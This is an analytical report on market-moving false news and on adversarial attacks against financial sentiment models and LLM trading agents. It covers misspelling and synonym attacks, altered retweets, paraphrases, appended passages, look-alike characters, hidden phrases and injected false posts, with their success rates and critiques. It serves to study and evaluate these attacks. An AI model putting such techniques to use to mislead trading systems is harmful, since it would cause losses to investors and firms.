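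Jakob had recently left his job at Internet Wire, a press release distributor. On the evening of 24 August 2000 he emailed the company under a false name, claimed to act for Emulex, and attached a release. According to the release, Emulex's chief executive had resigned, the company would report a loss instead of a profit, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, was investigating its accounts. The SEC's complaint (2000), filed a week later, gives the times of the events that followed, and its *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) gives the share prices.

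| New York time, 25 August 2000 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:30 | Internet Wire publishes the false release |
| 10:13 | A news service runs a headline based on it |
| 10:13 to 10:29 | 2.3 million shares change hands and the price falls from $103.94 to $43.00 |
| 10:29 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading after Emulex denies the release |
| Close of trading | The price is back at $105.75 |

The company's market value fell by as much as $2.2 billion. The collapse began 43 minutes after the release became public, so the news headline probably mattered more than the original text. Investors either trusted the news service more or had not seen the release.

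Jakob bought back the shares he owed just before the halt and made over $54,000, so he paid about $62 a share. Minutes later, knowing that the bad news was false, he bought another 3,500 shares from sellers who did not know this. He sold them three days later for a profit of over $186,000. More than three quarters of his $241,000 total gain therefore came from the recovery.

According to the SEC, Jakob misled the staff at Internet Wire, the news editors who repeated the story, and the investors who sold. The SEC did not mention trading programs. Jakob pleaded guilty to securities and wire fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison. In a separate civil case, he had to give up about $353,000 in gains, avoided losses and interest, and pay a $102,642 penalty.

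### Three attempts by one man

James Craig, a trader in Scotland, tried something similar on Twitter in 2013 and made almost no money. He imitated the accounts of Muddy Waters and Citron Research, two firms known for critical reports on companies. He copied their logos and used similar handles, such as @Mudd1waters in place of @muddywatersre. His tweets claimed that the authorities were investigating a company or had seized its records. The SEC's complaint (2015) describes three attempts.

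| Company | First false tweet | Start of the fall | Size of the fall | Craig's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | 29 January, 11:44 am | 2:19 pm | $12.35 to $8.87 (28%) | about $9 |
| Sarepta | 30 January, 11:15 am | 11:18 am | $29.30 to $24.50 (16%) | about $88 |
| Intuitive Surgical | 9 July, 11:28 am | no reaction | none | did not trade |

Both falls ended quickly. Nasdaq automatically halted trading in Audience at 2:22 pm, the real Muddy Waters called the tweets a hoax at 2:30, and by 2:38 the price was back to about $12.28. Sarepta had recovered to about $28.32 by 11:23 am. Craig bought shares on both days, about ten minutes after the price began to fall, and missed the lowest prices.

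He spent $3,549 on Audience and $19,537 on Sarepta. Even if he had bought at the lowest prices and sold after they recovered, he would have made only about $4,400. Other investors lost an estimated $1.5 million by selling while the prices were down, so a false story can do far more damage than its author gains in profit.

The delays suggest that people, rather than programs, were the first to act on the tweets. A program that traded on Craig's tweets would have acted within seconds, but Audience's share price did not begin to fall for more than two and a half hours, and Sarepta's took about three minutes. A program limited to a fixed list of trusted accounts would have excluded his tweets because his accounts were new, whereas a person could easily recognise the logo and overlook the handle. Programs that follow prices may still have joined the selling once it started.

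A grand jury indicted Craig in the United States. A Scottish sheriff ruled that his extradition would be lawful, according to BBC News in *Scot accused of US fraud loses extradition case*, but the UK Supreme Court set the extradition order aside in 2022. In the civil case, he did not admit the allegations but agreed to a court order against further violations. He had to pay $217, including interest, according to the SEC's *Court Enters Final Judgment Against James Alan Craig* (2019).

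### The hijacked Associated Press account

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, one of the largest news agencies. At 1:07:50 pm in New York they posted: "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The main share indexes fell by about 1% within minutes. In *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack*, Miedema put the temporary loss in value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, at $136.5 billion.

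The indexes recovered almost as fast. The $136.5 billion figure measures the fall in the value of every share in the index, most of which nobody sold during those minutes. Only people who sold near the bottom made a lasting loss, and those who bought from them gained.

The account's reputation made the tweet unusually hard to dismiss. An executive at one analytics company told Carrier Management (2013) that the wording could have shown it was fake, because AP writes "President Obama" or "Obama", not "Barack Obama". Another company, Dataminr, used a tweet from a reporter in the White House to warn its clients at 1:11 pm that hackers had probably taken over the account. The warning came less than four minutes after the false tweet, but prices were already recovering.

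In 2016 US prosecutors charged two members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported the Syrian government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* lists charges including computer intrusion and a hoax about a terrorist attack. None of the charges was for market manipulation, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the hackers traded on the tweet. Prosecutors believed both men were in Syria.

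### Whether programs sold first

Many news reports blamed trading programs for the crash. Some programs could have sold because of the false text in the tweet. Others could have contributed without processing the text, by selling because prices were falling or by withdrawing offers to buy.

Some trading programs could read the tweet. Gandel explained in *Tweet Retreat* (2013) that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold news in a form that trading programs could use, with a sentiment ranking for individual words. Another company, Streambase, had let its clients feed tweets into their trading programs since 2009.

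Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex nevertheless thought that people made the first trades. In his data, high-frequency firms, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Most of their programs would have needed only milliseconds to react, and most responded only to scheduled events such as the monthly jobs figures. He believed that programs followed once the selling began.

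Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, gave the opposite account two weeks later. He wrote that a program had started the selling when it detected combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House" from a trusted source. But regulators had not identified the firm, so it is hard to see how anyone could have known what its program was set to detect.

The 15-second delay does not show whether people or programs reacted to the tweet. A person can read a dozen words and place an order in that time, but a slow program, or one that waited for other accounts to repeat the news, could have taken as long. Rogow also reported that some traders' programs stayed out of the crash because they found no confirmation from other sources. If he was right, those programs did read the tweet, and their designers had prepared for a false one.

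The evidence for the indirect effects is better. Carrier Management reported that automatic stop-loss orders, which sell a share once it drops to a set price, added to the selling, and that firms that normally stand ready to buy withdrew their bids. Neither reaction requires a program to interpret a tweet. Bart Chilton, a commissioner of the agency that regulates US futures markets, said high-frequency traders had probably made money both as prices fell and as they recovered, but his statement, *Meltdown Moments* (Chilton, 2013), contained no trading data.

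*Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* concluded that the speed of the crash and the secrecy of the trading programs made cause and effect difficult to establish. The tweet certainly caused the fall, and programs very probably made it faster, but it remains unproven whether any program sold because of the tweet's words.

### When programs misread ordinary news

A study of ordinary news gives stronger evidence that programs trade on text. Some companies sell news analytics, which are automatic judgements of whether an article is relevant to a company and whether the news is good or bad for it. *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2020) examines articles that one provider's software had judged inaccurately.

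Von Beschwitz and colleagues could identify the misjudged articles because the provider released new versions of its product and, as they explained in an earlier draft, the judgements changed between versions. The mistakes moved prices slightly, and the market soon corrected the moves, so traders were not responding only to what the articles reported. A 2018 version of the study added evidence that high-frequency traders used the analytics to decide whether to buy or sell.

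Nobody wrote these articles to fool the software, so the study does not show that an attacker could make money this way. Its results suggest that this would be difficult because the distortion was small and soon disappeared, especially for someone who did not know in advance which articles the software would misjudge. However, the effect of news analytics was largest for press releases, which outsiders can sometimes forge, as Jakob did.

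### Two false reports that came true

On 9 January 2024, hackers took over the SEC's account on X, formerly Twitter, and falsely announced that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. The price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC corrected the post. The SEC approved the funds the next day. Eric Council, who had helped the hackers take over the phone number linked to the account, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy involving identity theft, and in May 2025 a court sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

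On the morning of 7 April 2025, as new US tariffs drove share prices down, posts on X falsely claimed that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had said Donald Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. An interviewer had asked Hassett about such a pause on television that morning, and he had not committed himself. The television channel CNBC repeated the claim, and Reuters then reported it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500, which had been down as much as 4.7% earlier in the session, was briefly up 3.4%. The White House called the report fake news, and most of the gain disappeared. Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries.

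Journalists were among the first people misled in this case, and they passed the claim on to a much larger audience. Trading programs very likely bought too, since many receive Reuters headlines directly, but the index alone cannot show how much of the buying was automatic. It is also unclear whether someone invented the claim or misunderstood the interview.

Both reports would have seemed plausible to a careful reader. Investors already expected the bitcoin approval and hoped for tariff relief, and both claims came true within two days. A trading system could therefore have rejected the reports only by checking where they came from.

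### False claims and misread texts

In all of these news cases, the text had the same meaning for software as for a human reader, so a more accurate language model would not have helped. A sentiment model that rated the AP tweet as very bad news would have interpreted it correctly, and a trading system that then sold shares would have responded reasonably to a false claim.

An attacker can also write text that a model misreads. Rizvani and colleagues replaced letters in a company's name with look-alike characters, so that a trading system might fail to match the headline to the company. They also added negative clauses to good news and hid those clauses from human readers. In both cases the visible headline is true, and an employee who checks the web page will find nothing wrong.

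The two methods call for different defences. A trading firm can guard against a false claim by checking the source and waiting for confirmation, as some firms apparently did in 2013. These checks would not help against a disguised headline from a reputable source, because the report itself is genuine. The firm has to clean that headline before the model processes it, as a spam filter can clean an email. Cleaning would not have changed the AP tweet, whose text was not disguised.

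Rizvani and colleagues cite the AP and Emulex cases as evidence that financial news can't be trusted. The cases support that general point, but both were false claims in plain words, so they are not precedents for disguised text. They are closer to what Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, call information injection, where a trading agent receives false but ordinary-looking news as evidence.

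The AP hack is an imperfect comparison because Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who can only post from a public account and cannot take over a major news outlet, whereas the AP hackers had one of the most trusted accounts on Twitter. Craig is closer to the attacker they assume. Two of his three attempts moved a price, and the third had no visible effect even though he used the same account as in the first attempt.

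### What the law covers

Rule 10b-5 is the main US rule against securities fraud. According to the SEC's complaint against Craig, it prohibits schemes to defraud, untrue or misleading statements of material fact, and practices that deceive any person, in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. The SEC must also show that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly.

Craig told another Twitter user that someone who posts false tweets is liable only if they profit from them. The rule does not require a profit, and the SEC sued him although he made less than $100. For futures and related contracts, a separate rule, 180.1, also covers attempted manipulation and reckless conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Recent Developments in CFTC Enforcement*.

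The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation has applied since 2016. Article 12 treats spreading false or misleading information, including rumours, as market manipulation if it is likely to give misleading signals about a financial instrument and the person spreading it knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading. The person does not have to trade. Article 15 also prohibits attempted manipulation.

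| | False claim | Text that a model misreads |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Rule 10b-5 | An untrue statement of material fact | Probably a scheme to defraud or a deceptive practice |
| European Union, Article 12 | Spreading false or misleading information | Possibly misleading information, or else a deception that affects the price |

The entries in the last column are interpretations, since none of the cases above involved such a text. A hidden sentence about losses that never happened is an untrue statement, even if only software reads it. Look-alike letters in a true headline are a harder case because they don't change the statement it makes. Prosecutors would have to argue that misleading a program deceives the people who rely on it, which seems reasonable but would be new. Boucher and colleagues raised the possibility that a company could disguise bad news in its own accounts so that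 automatic searches missed it. The argument would be even harder to make in that case, because any investor who opened the document could read the truth.

The difference between "knew" and "ought to have known" matters most for people who repeat a false report. Someone who honestly passed on the tariff story would be hard to pursue under Rule 10b-5. In Europe, a trader who carelessly spread a similar story could be liable. For journalists, however, Article 21 requires authorities to take press freedom into account, unless the journalists profited or meant to mislead the market. Knowledge would probably be easier to prove in cases of disguised text, because people seldom disguise text by accident.

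## Attacks on sentiment models, 2018 to 2026

An attacker who wants a sentiment model to misclassify true news has to find wording that changes the model's output but not a reader's judgment. Researchers had methods for doing this with film reviews before they tried it on tweets about shares and on financial news.

### TextBugger and the commercial services

By 2018, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon offered sentiment analysis over the internet. A customer sent a text and got back a label, such as positive or negative, with a confidence value. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) attacked these four services and six other services and models without knowing how any of them worked inside. The confidence values gave the attackers feedback that a mail provider normally withholds.

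TextBugger ranks words by their effect, as the attacks on neural spam filters do, but adds two steps. Before ranking words, the attacker submits each sentence separately, sets aside those whose label differs from the whole text's, and starts with the remaining sentence that gets the highest confidence. Then, for each influential word, the attacker makes five altered versions and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most.

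Ranking the sentences first saves queries. In a review of 12 sentences with 18 words each, ranking every word would take 216 queries. Ranking the sentences takes 12, and ranking the words of the top-ranked sentence takes 18 more.

The five versions of "foolish" are "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly". The first four are misspellings, and the fifth comes from a list of words that people use in similar ways. Even capitalising the "n" of "no" helped to reverse one verdict, possibly because the model had learned "No" and "no" as different words.

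The table gives the share of attacks that changed the service's label. The long reviews averaged 216 words and the short ones 32. DeepWordBug is the earlier letter-changing attack by Gao and colleagues.

| Service | DeepWordBug, long reviews | TextBugger, long reviews | Words TextBugger changed, long reviews | TextBugger, short reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 86.9% |
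| IBM | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 98.8% |
| Microsoft | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% | 96.8% |
| Amazon | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% | 95.7% |

It took an average of two or three altered words to change the Amazon service's classification of a long review, and about 19 to change IBM's. TextBugger did better than DeepWordBug partly because it compares several changes and keeps the most damaging one, instead of picking one at random as DeepWordBug does.

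Someone who plants news cannot see a trading system's confidence values, so the success rates of attacks developed on one model and used on another are more relevant to trading. Li and colleagues altered film reviews using their own models, then submitted them to five outside services and models. The alterations changed only between 14.5% and 39.5% of the verdicts.

Correcting the long reviews with Microsoft's spelling checker also reduced the attack's success rate, from 100% to 32% against Microsoft's sentiment service and to 21% against Amazon's. But the checker undid fewer than a tenth of the word substitutions, so an attacker could switch to those. Retraining one of the researchers' own models on 2,000 altered reviews cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 12% and lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by only two percentage points. In this test, as in Lowd and Meek's retraining experiment,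 the attacker did not adapt.

The companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the flaws in their next versions, so the success rates apply to the services of 2018 and may not hold for later ones. Misspellings are also poorly suited to financial news, because an editor would notice "fo0lish" in a headline, though they are less conspicuous in a tweet.

### From tweets to simulated trades

*On the Robustness of Sentiment Analysis for Stock Price Forecasting* extended the question to finance. It attacked a system that forecast share prices from the sentiment of tweets, without changing the training data, and measured the damage with a simulated portfolio. The follow-up, *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems* (Deza, Travers and colleagues, 2021), describes such a system in detail.

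The researchers chose eight large US companies at random and collected five years of tweets about them. FinBERT scored each tweet, and the system summarised the previous day's tweets in 13 numbers, such as the average positive score, the share of negative tweets and the average number of likes. A neural network then forecast the change in share price from the opening to the close of trading. If the forecast rise exceeded a threshold, the system bought at the opening price and sold at the close.

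Deza and colleagues designed their method so that a firm could stress-test its own model. It calculates which of the 13 numbers most affects the forecast, moves that number slightly, and repeats. It skips any change that would take a number outside its historical range. For Charter Communications, a cable company, pushing the forecasts upwards had the following effects.

| Rule for buying | Days with a trade | Average return per trade |
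|---|---|---|
| Any forecast rise, before | 40.0% | 0.32% |
| Any forecast rise, after | 74.7% | 0.17% |
| Large forecast rise only, before | 7.4% | 0.73% |
| Large forecast rise only, after | 26.3% | 0.27% |

The average trade became much less profitable, but there were many more trades. Multiplying the two columns gives a total return that hardly changed under the first rule and rose by about a third under the second. Trading costs would make the attack more harmful. If each trade cost 0.1%, the first rule would lose about 40% of its total return and the second about 4%.

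A wrong forecast costs money only if it leads to a bad order. If an attack lowers a predicted price rise from 4% to 2%, a system that buys on any positive forecast still places the same order. The original forecast may also have been wrong. On shares of the software company Autodesk, the system lost 11.3% without any attack, in a period when holding the shares would have earned 18.0%. Pushing the average forecast up or down reduced the loss to between 8% and 9%. For BorgWarner, a maker of car parts, the same two changes turned a gain of 4.3% into losses of more than 4%.

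In these tests, the researchers had full access to the model and changed the 13 numbers directly, without writing any tweets. An outsider would have to post enough tweets of the right kind to move the daily averages. Two of the companies had more than 700,000 tweets each over the five years, so a handful of posts would hardly have changed their averages. Diamondback Energy had 16,500, or about nine a day, so its averages would have been much easier to move.

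### One changed word in a retweet

In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote the tweets for their attack themselves. An attacker can't edit another person's tweet but can post a near copy as a quote tweet, which a system that collects tweets about a company may pick up. In their example, the mining company BHP had announced that it was splitting off some of its assets, with details "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". The attacker's copy replaced "filled" with "exercised". Adding this copy to the input of Stocknet, a forecasting model, changed its prediction for BHP's shares from up to down.

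The attacker has to choose a tweet to copy, a word to change and a replacement for it:

choose tweet i, word j and replacement k to maximise the model's error on (recent tweets + altered copy of tweet i, recent prices)

The replacements come from a list of words with similar uses. One budget limits the number of copied tweets, and another limits the number of changed words in each copy. Suppose a company has five tweets of 15 words each, with five possible replacements per word. There are 375 ways to post one copy with one changed word, and an attacker who could query the model might try them all. But there are more than 56,000 ways to post altered copies of two of the tweets, with one changed word in each.

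Xie and colleagues avoid testing every combination of tweet, word and replacement by first giving each option a weight, then using the model's gradients to adjust the weights in ways that increase its error. Three tweets might start with equal weights and end at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The attacker then copies the first tweet and ignores the others. One version of the method adjusts the weights for the tweet, word and replacement together, and another alternates between them.

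They tested both versions on data for 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. They attacked Stocknet and two simpler neural networks, all of which used tweets and prices to predict whether a stock would rise or fall the next day. The table shows how often one copied tweet with one changed word reversed a correct prediction.

| Model | Random choices | Choices adjusted together | Choices adjusted in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
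| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

These rates are far below TextBugger's, largely because the original tweet stays in the input beside the altered copy. The attack worked much better when the altered tweet replaced the original, but no outsider could do that on Twitter. Allowing more tweets and words helped only a little. Deleting a word instead of replacing it reversed 10% to 12% of predictions, and against FinLSTM it did no better than deleting a random word.

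Reversing a sixth of the correct predictions would still hurt a model with only a slight advantage. Xie and colleagues put the best accuracy for such forecasts at about 60%. If an attack reversed only correct predictions, and 16.8% of them, accuracy would fall to about 50%, no better than chance. But an attacker would have to know the next day's prices to tell which predictions were correct. If the attack also reversed 16.8% of the wrong predictions, making them right, accuracy would fall only to about 57%.

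The researchers then simulated an investor who started with $10,000, divided the money equally each day among the stocks that Stocknet predicted would rise, and sold them the next day. After about two years the portfolio was worth 75% of its starting value without the attack and 43% with it, a difference of $3,200. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* gives the final values as $7,000 and $3,800, which differ by the same amount. The strategy lost a quarter of the money even without the attack, so no sensible investor would have followed it for two years. If the simulated attacker attacked only correct predictions, as in the other tests, the extra loss overestimates what a real attacker could cause.

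Both versions of the attack use information from inside the target model, and Xie and colleagues left attacks without such access to future work. Their experiments therefore do not support what Wang told IBM Research, that "you don't need access to an investor's model or data" and that a few hundred fake accounts would be enough. An outsider could prepare tweets using a surrogate model, but Xie and colleagues did not test whether such tweets would also fool the target. The three models came from academic research, and IBM Research reported that traders probably did not use them directly.

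Who would gain from the attack is also unclear. Wang told Laws (2022), for a University of Illinois news story, that it targets one investor's predictions, not the share price. Xie added that attackers could not see the results, and compared them to people who disturb the market without seeking personal gain. Wang thought the most likely attacker was a rival firm, which could switch off its own model for ten to thirty minutes, mislead everyone else's models and trade against those firms. The study did not test an attack that fast, because its simulated investor traded only once a day.

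### Rewritten sentences

Language models can rewrite a whole sentence, which avoids the odd spellings and misplaced words of earlier attacks. Leippold, a finance researcher, first used GPT-3 to reword financial sentences. He found that methods that count positive and negative words were much easier to mislead than FinBERT, which uses context.

FinBERT resisted the next attempt less well. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) had GPT-4o reword sentences from three public collections: the Financial PhraseBank, financial tweets, and news about named companies. They used careful instructions and a similarity measure to keep the new sentences close in meaning but different in structure. The rewrites changed the classifications of both FinBERT and FinGPT, another financial language model, for what Leippold and Turetken call a substantial proportion of the sentences in each collection.

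They describe the attack as white-box, which usually means the attacker can see everything inside the model. GPT-4o can write paraphrases without that access, but choosing the ones that work requires at least the target model's classifications, and gradients or confidence values would make the search faster. Anyone can download and inspect FinBERT, so the distinction hardly matters there. It matters a great deal when a firm has trained its own model or altered a public one, because the attacker must then hope that a paraphrase found on another model also works on the firm's.

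### Added sentences

In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues leave the original sentence unchanged and add a passage after it. The attack first searches for a string of word fragments that makes the model give the wrong output. As in the tweet study, the search works with mixtures of fragments, which it can adjust gradually, and then narrows each mixture down to a single fragment. The result is gibberish, so a second language model turns it into fluent text. The passage acts much like a trigger phrase planted during training, but it works on unpoisoned models.

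Against FinBERT, the attack succeeded on 91.3% to 93.4% of the texts, depending on the collection and the original label. TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, succeeded on 6% to 9%. The paper's headline figure of 93.4% is the highest of 32 results for four models, and the lowest was 84.5%.

| Version of the attack | Success | Naturalness (1 to 5) | Similarity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
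| Full method | 92.5% | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Without the rewriting into fluent text | 93.1% | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| Random search instead of gradients | 12.3% | 3.9 | 0.65 |

The last row, where the attack had no gradients and mostly failed, is the most useful for judging the threat. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that needing full access limits the attack's use against closed systems. An outsider could use a smarter search than random guessing, so their true success rate probably lies between 12% and 93%.

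Fluent text also made the attack hard to filter out. A filter that rejects improbable strings of words lowered its success rate only to 88%, and retraining FinBERT on altered texts lowered it to 75%. The researchers also attacked three financial agents, programs in which a language model does an analyst's work. The attack cut the accuracy of one of them, FinRobot running on Qwen3-8B, from 89% to 36%. The paper reports this 53-point drop as a 53% success rate, but the drop equals about 60% of the answers that had been right.

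### Companies that write for software

Companies have a more ordinary reason to choose their words with software in mind, which is that programs read their filings. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang measured machine readership by how often programs downloaded a company's filings from the SEC's website. They identified programs mainly by behaviour, such as opening the filings of dozens of companies in one day, which few people do.

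Companies that could expect more machine readers wrote filings that were easier for software to process. In 2011 two finance professors, Loughran and McDonald, published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and many investors and researchers adopted it. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on those words, but did not cut back in the same way on words that only an older, general-purpose list counted as negative. A general shift towards cheerful language would not easily explain this difference, because a human reader would have noticed both kinds of word.

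A company can use a published word list to look up which words count against it and to score a draft before releasing it. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of test messages to learn which words affected the filter. As more companies avoid the listed words, investors learn less from the words that remain, much as good words became a weaker sign of legitimate email once spam was full of them.

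Formatting a table so that software can read it correctly is harmless and helps everyone who uses the numbers. Replacing a listed word with an unlisted one is harder to classify. Companies have always tried to present bad results kindly, and an investor who reads the filing still learns what happened. But if a company swaps words only to raise its sentiment score, this is arguably manipulation, because readers who see only the score get a better impression than the facts justify, even though every sentence in the filing is true. The study measured choices across thousands of filings and cannot show the purpose behind any one of them, so it is better described as evidence of adaptation, some of which may be intended to mislead.

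### Who judged that the meaning was the same

An attack of this kind succeeds only if the model misclassifies the new text. If a paraphrase has changed the meaning, the new classification may be correct. The studies checked this in very different ways.

| Study | Change to the text | Check on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Letters and single words | Calculated similarity, then human readers |
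| Xie and colleagues | One word in a copied tweet | Replacements limited to words with similar uses |
| Leippold and Turetken | Whole sentences | Calculated similarity |
| Liu and colleagues | An added passage | Calculated similarity, and a language model's rating of naturalness |

TextBugger has the best evidence that the changes have almost no effect on how readers label a text. Li and colleagues asked 297 people to label original and altered texts. Their answers matched the original label for 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. Participants also marked 30% of the added errors as suspicious, compared with 38% of the errors already in the texts. The texts were film reviews and online comments, whose writers usually make their opinions obvious.

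The calculated checks convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the two lists:

similarity = (p · q) / (|p| × |q|)

Here p · q multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |p| and |q| are the lengths of the lists treated as arrows. Identical texts score 1, but texts with opposite meanings can also score highly. In an embedding of three numbers, with the first two for the topic and the third for good or bad news, "profit rose" might be (3, 3, 1) and "profit fell" (3, 3, −1). Their similarity is 17/19, or 0.89, which is higher than the 0.85 that Liu and colleagues report and above the 0.8 threshold in TextBugger. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and may separate such sentences better, but Li and colleagues found that one common method placed "better" close to "worst", and they chose another for that reason.

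The tweet example has a related fault. "Filled" and its replacement, "exercised", may count as similar because traders fill orders and exercise options, but English speakers don't say that details are "exercised in on Tuesday". Laws described "exercised" as a negative term, along with "unsettled", which replaced "alert". If readers also find the new words more negative, the model has correctly detected a change in tone.

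Attacks that add passages are the most doubtful, because the additions can change the meaning of the text. If a company reports lower profits and the next sentence promises record orders, the whole text is more favourable than the first sentence alone, so a model that changes its label is not making an error. If the promise is invented, the attack is an ordinary false claim. Liu and colleagues call their texts imperceptible to human evaluators, but the naturalness scores come from a language model, and a fluent sentence can still add new information.

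Financial sentiment is also harder to label than a film critic's opinion. One sentence in the Financial PhraseBank reports that earnings at Orion, a drug company, fell because it spent more on research and marketing. Experts labelling from an investor's point of view marked the sentence negative. A paraphrase might read "Orion stepped up its investment in research and marketing, which held back third-quarter earnings". The facts are nearly the same, but the emphasis is more favourable, and two experts might disagree about the label. A model that labels the paraphrase neutral is wrong if the label is meant to describe the facts, but may be right if it is meant to describe the tone.

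A fair test would ask people who have not seen the originals what the rewritten sentences mean for the company. Suppose a model changes its label on 90 of 100 rewritten sentences, and readers agree with the new label on 30 of those. The model has made 60 errors, so the attack's success rate drops from 90% to 60%. None of the three financial studies reports this correction, so their success rates are best taken as upper limits.

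How much the correction matters depends on who is attacking. A company that publishes a misleading filing can face legal action, so it needs wording that improves the score without changing the facts. An anonymous account that copies a tweet has less to lose, and needs only a sentence that the trading system will collect and nobody will bother to report.

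## Attacks on trading systems that use language models, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, researchers attacked complete trading systems that use language models and recorded how the simulated orders changed. In some of these systems, the model only scores headlines, and a fixed formula decides what to buy. In others, the model is an agent that uses both news and prices to choose the order itself. According to Wang and Saxena, the brokers Robinhood, Interactive Brokers and Public.com began offering such agents to the public in 2026.

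### One day of altered headlines

Rizvani and colleagues attacked their own prototype, whose trading signal is a weighted average of a price forecast and the stock's mean headline sentiment over seven days. A neural network makes the forecast from the last 50 days of prices and trading volumes, and FinBERT scores the headlines. In a backtest from February 2024 to April 2025, the system started with $1 million and traded shares in ten large US companies. It returned 7.9% with the price forecast alone and 19.22% with the headlines added.

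The simulated attacker could alter one stock's headlines on a single day, for instance by being a dishonest editor or by intercepting the text on its way to the firm. One attack put look-alike letters in the company's name, and the other added a hidden phrase about losses and layoffs. The researchers tried each attack on every stock and every day with news, which took about 8,000 backtests.

| | Look-alike letters | Hidden phrase |
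|---|---|---|
| Effect on headlines | 99.1% matched to no correct stock | 65.6% reversed in sentiment |
| Average change in return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Worst case | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

An average attack with look-alike letters therefore cost the fund about $36,700. The fund still made a profit of more than 15%, so its managers would have had little reason to suspect anything. In both worst cases, the attacker altered Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024. Altering Nvidia's headlines with look-alike letters the next day would have raised the fund's return by 4.58 points. An attacker could not have known beforehand which day would do harm.

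### How far one day moves the average

In the earlier example, three headlines scored +0.8, +0.6 and +0.7. If a hidden phrase changed the +0.7 to −0.9, the daily mean would fall from 0.70 to 0.17, but the seven-day average would fall by only about 0.08. With a news weight of 0.1, the trading signal would fall by 0.008, which would cancel a purchase only if the signal had been within 0.008 of the threshold.

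The simulated attacker altered all of a stock's headlines for the day, which has a larger effect. On 1 August 2024, the hidden phrase lowered the mean for Nvidia's eight matched headlines from +0.45 to −0.94. That reduces the seven-day average by 0.20. Look-alike letters made the system miss all eight headlines, which reduces the average by about 0.06 if a day without headlines counts as neutral.

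The hidden phrase should therefore do more damage, and for Nvidia it did, with an average loss of 3.2 points against 1.7 for look-alike letters. Across all ten stocks, however, look-alike letters did more damage. They also changed at least one trading decision in every run. On some of those days, the missing headlines must have been close to neutral, so losing them hardly moved the average. It is surprising that the decisions still changed.

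### Would any small change have cost as much?

A missed purchase leaves the fund with more cash, which changes what it can buy on every later day. Rizvani and colleagues describe this cascade, which cost $177,000 in the worst case. If a fund commits 5% of its capital to each trade, it would lose only about $50,000 if a whole position became worthless, so most of the loss would come from later trades.

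The value of the news also doesn't easily explain the average loss. All the headlines about ten companies over 14 months added 11.3 points to the return. Disrupting one company's headlines for one day removed 3.67 points, almost a third of that gain, although the attacker could choose from about 4,000 combinations of company and day. When the researchers used another language model instead of FinBERT to score every headline, the return never fell by more than about 4 points.

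These comparisons suggest that the backtest reacts strongly to small changes of any kind. Most attacks lowered the return, but that could still fit this explanation, because the researchers compared every attacked run with the same clean run. If slightly different versions of the backtest usually return about 15.5%, and the clean run happened to return 19.22%, almost any change will appear to lower the return by about 3.7 points. Running 8,000 attacks would not remove this bias, because it would affect every comparison.

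A control run would make a change that should not matter, such as raising one stock's sentiment by 0.01 on one day, and repeat this for every stock and day. If these small changes also cost 3.5 points on average, the attack itself would account for less than 0.2 points. If they cost 0.1, the attack would account for nearly all of the loss. Rizvani and colleagues report no such control, which weakens their dollar figures but not their finding that the model misread the headlines.

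*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with three analyst agents, for social media, news and company accounts, and a coordinator that combined their views. The system traded Apple shares in November 2021 while false posts made up between 15% and 75% of what the social-media analyst read. Posts that were always negative lowered the month's return by 0.6 to 4.4 points, while posts that were positive or negative at random, which were close to a control, raised it by 0.9 to 2.3 points.

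Even undirected posts changed the result by up to half as much as the hostile campaign did, but they did not cause losses. This comparison makes it more likely that the negative content caused the damage. But it covers only one stock in one month. Apple's shares were rising, so an agent that turned pessimistic would miss gains, whereas in a falling month the same posts might have saved money.

### Ten models compared

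Rizvani and colleagues repeated both attacks with nine other models, which they tested in July and August 2025. Later models may do better.

| Model | Headlines matched, no attack | Matched, look-alike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden phrase | Return without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% | 15.8% |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% | 86.4% | 16.5% |
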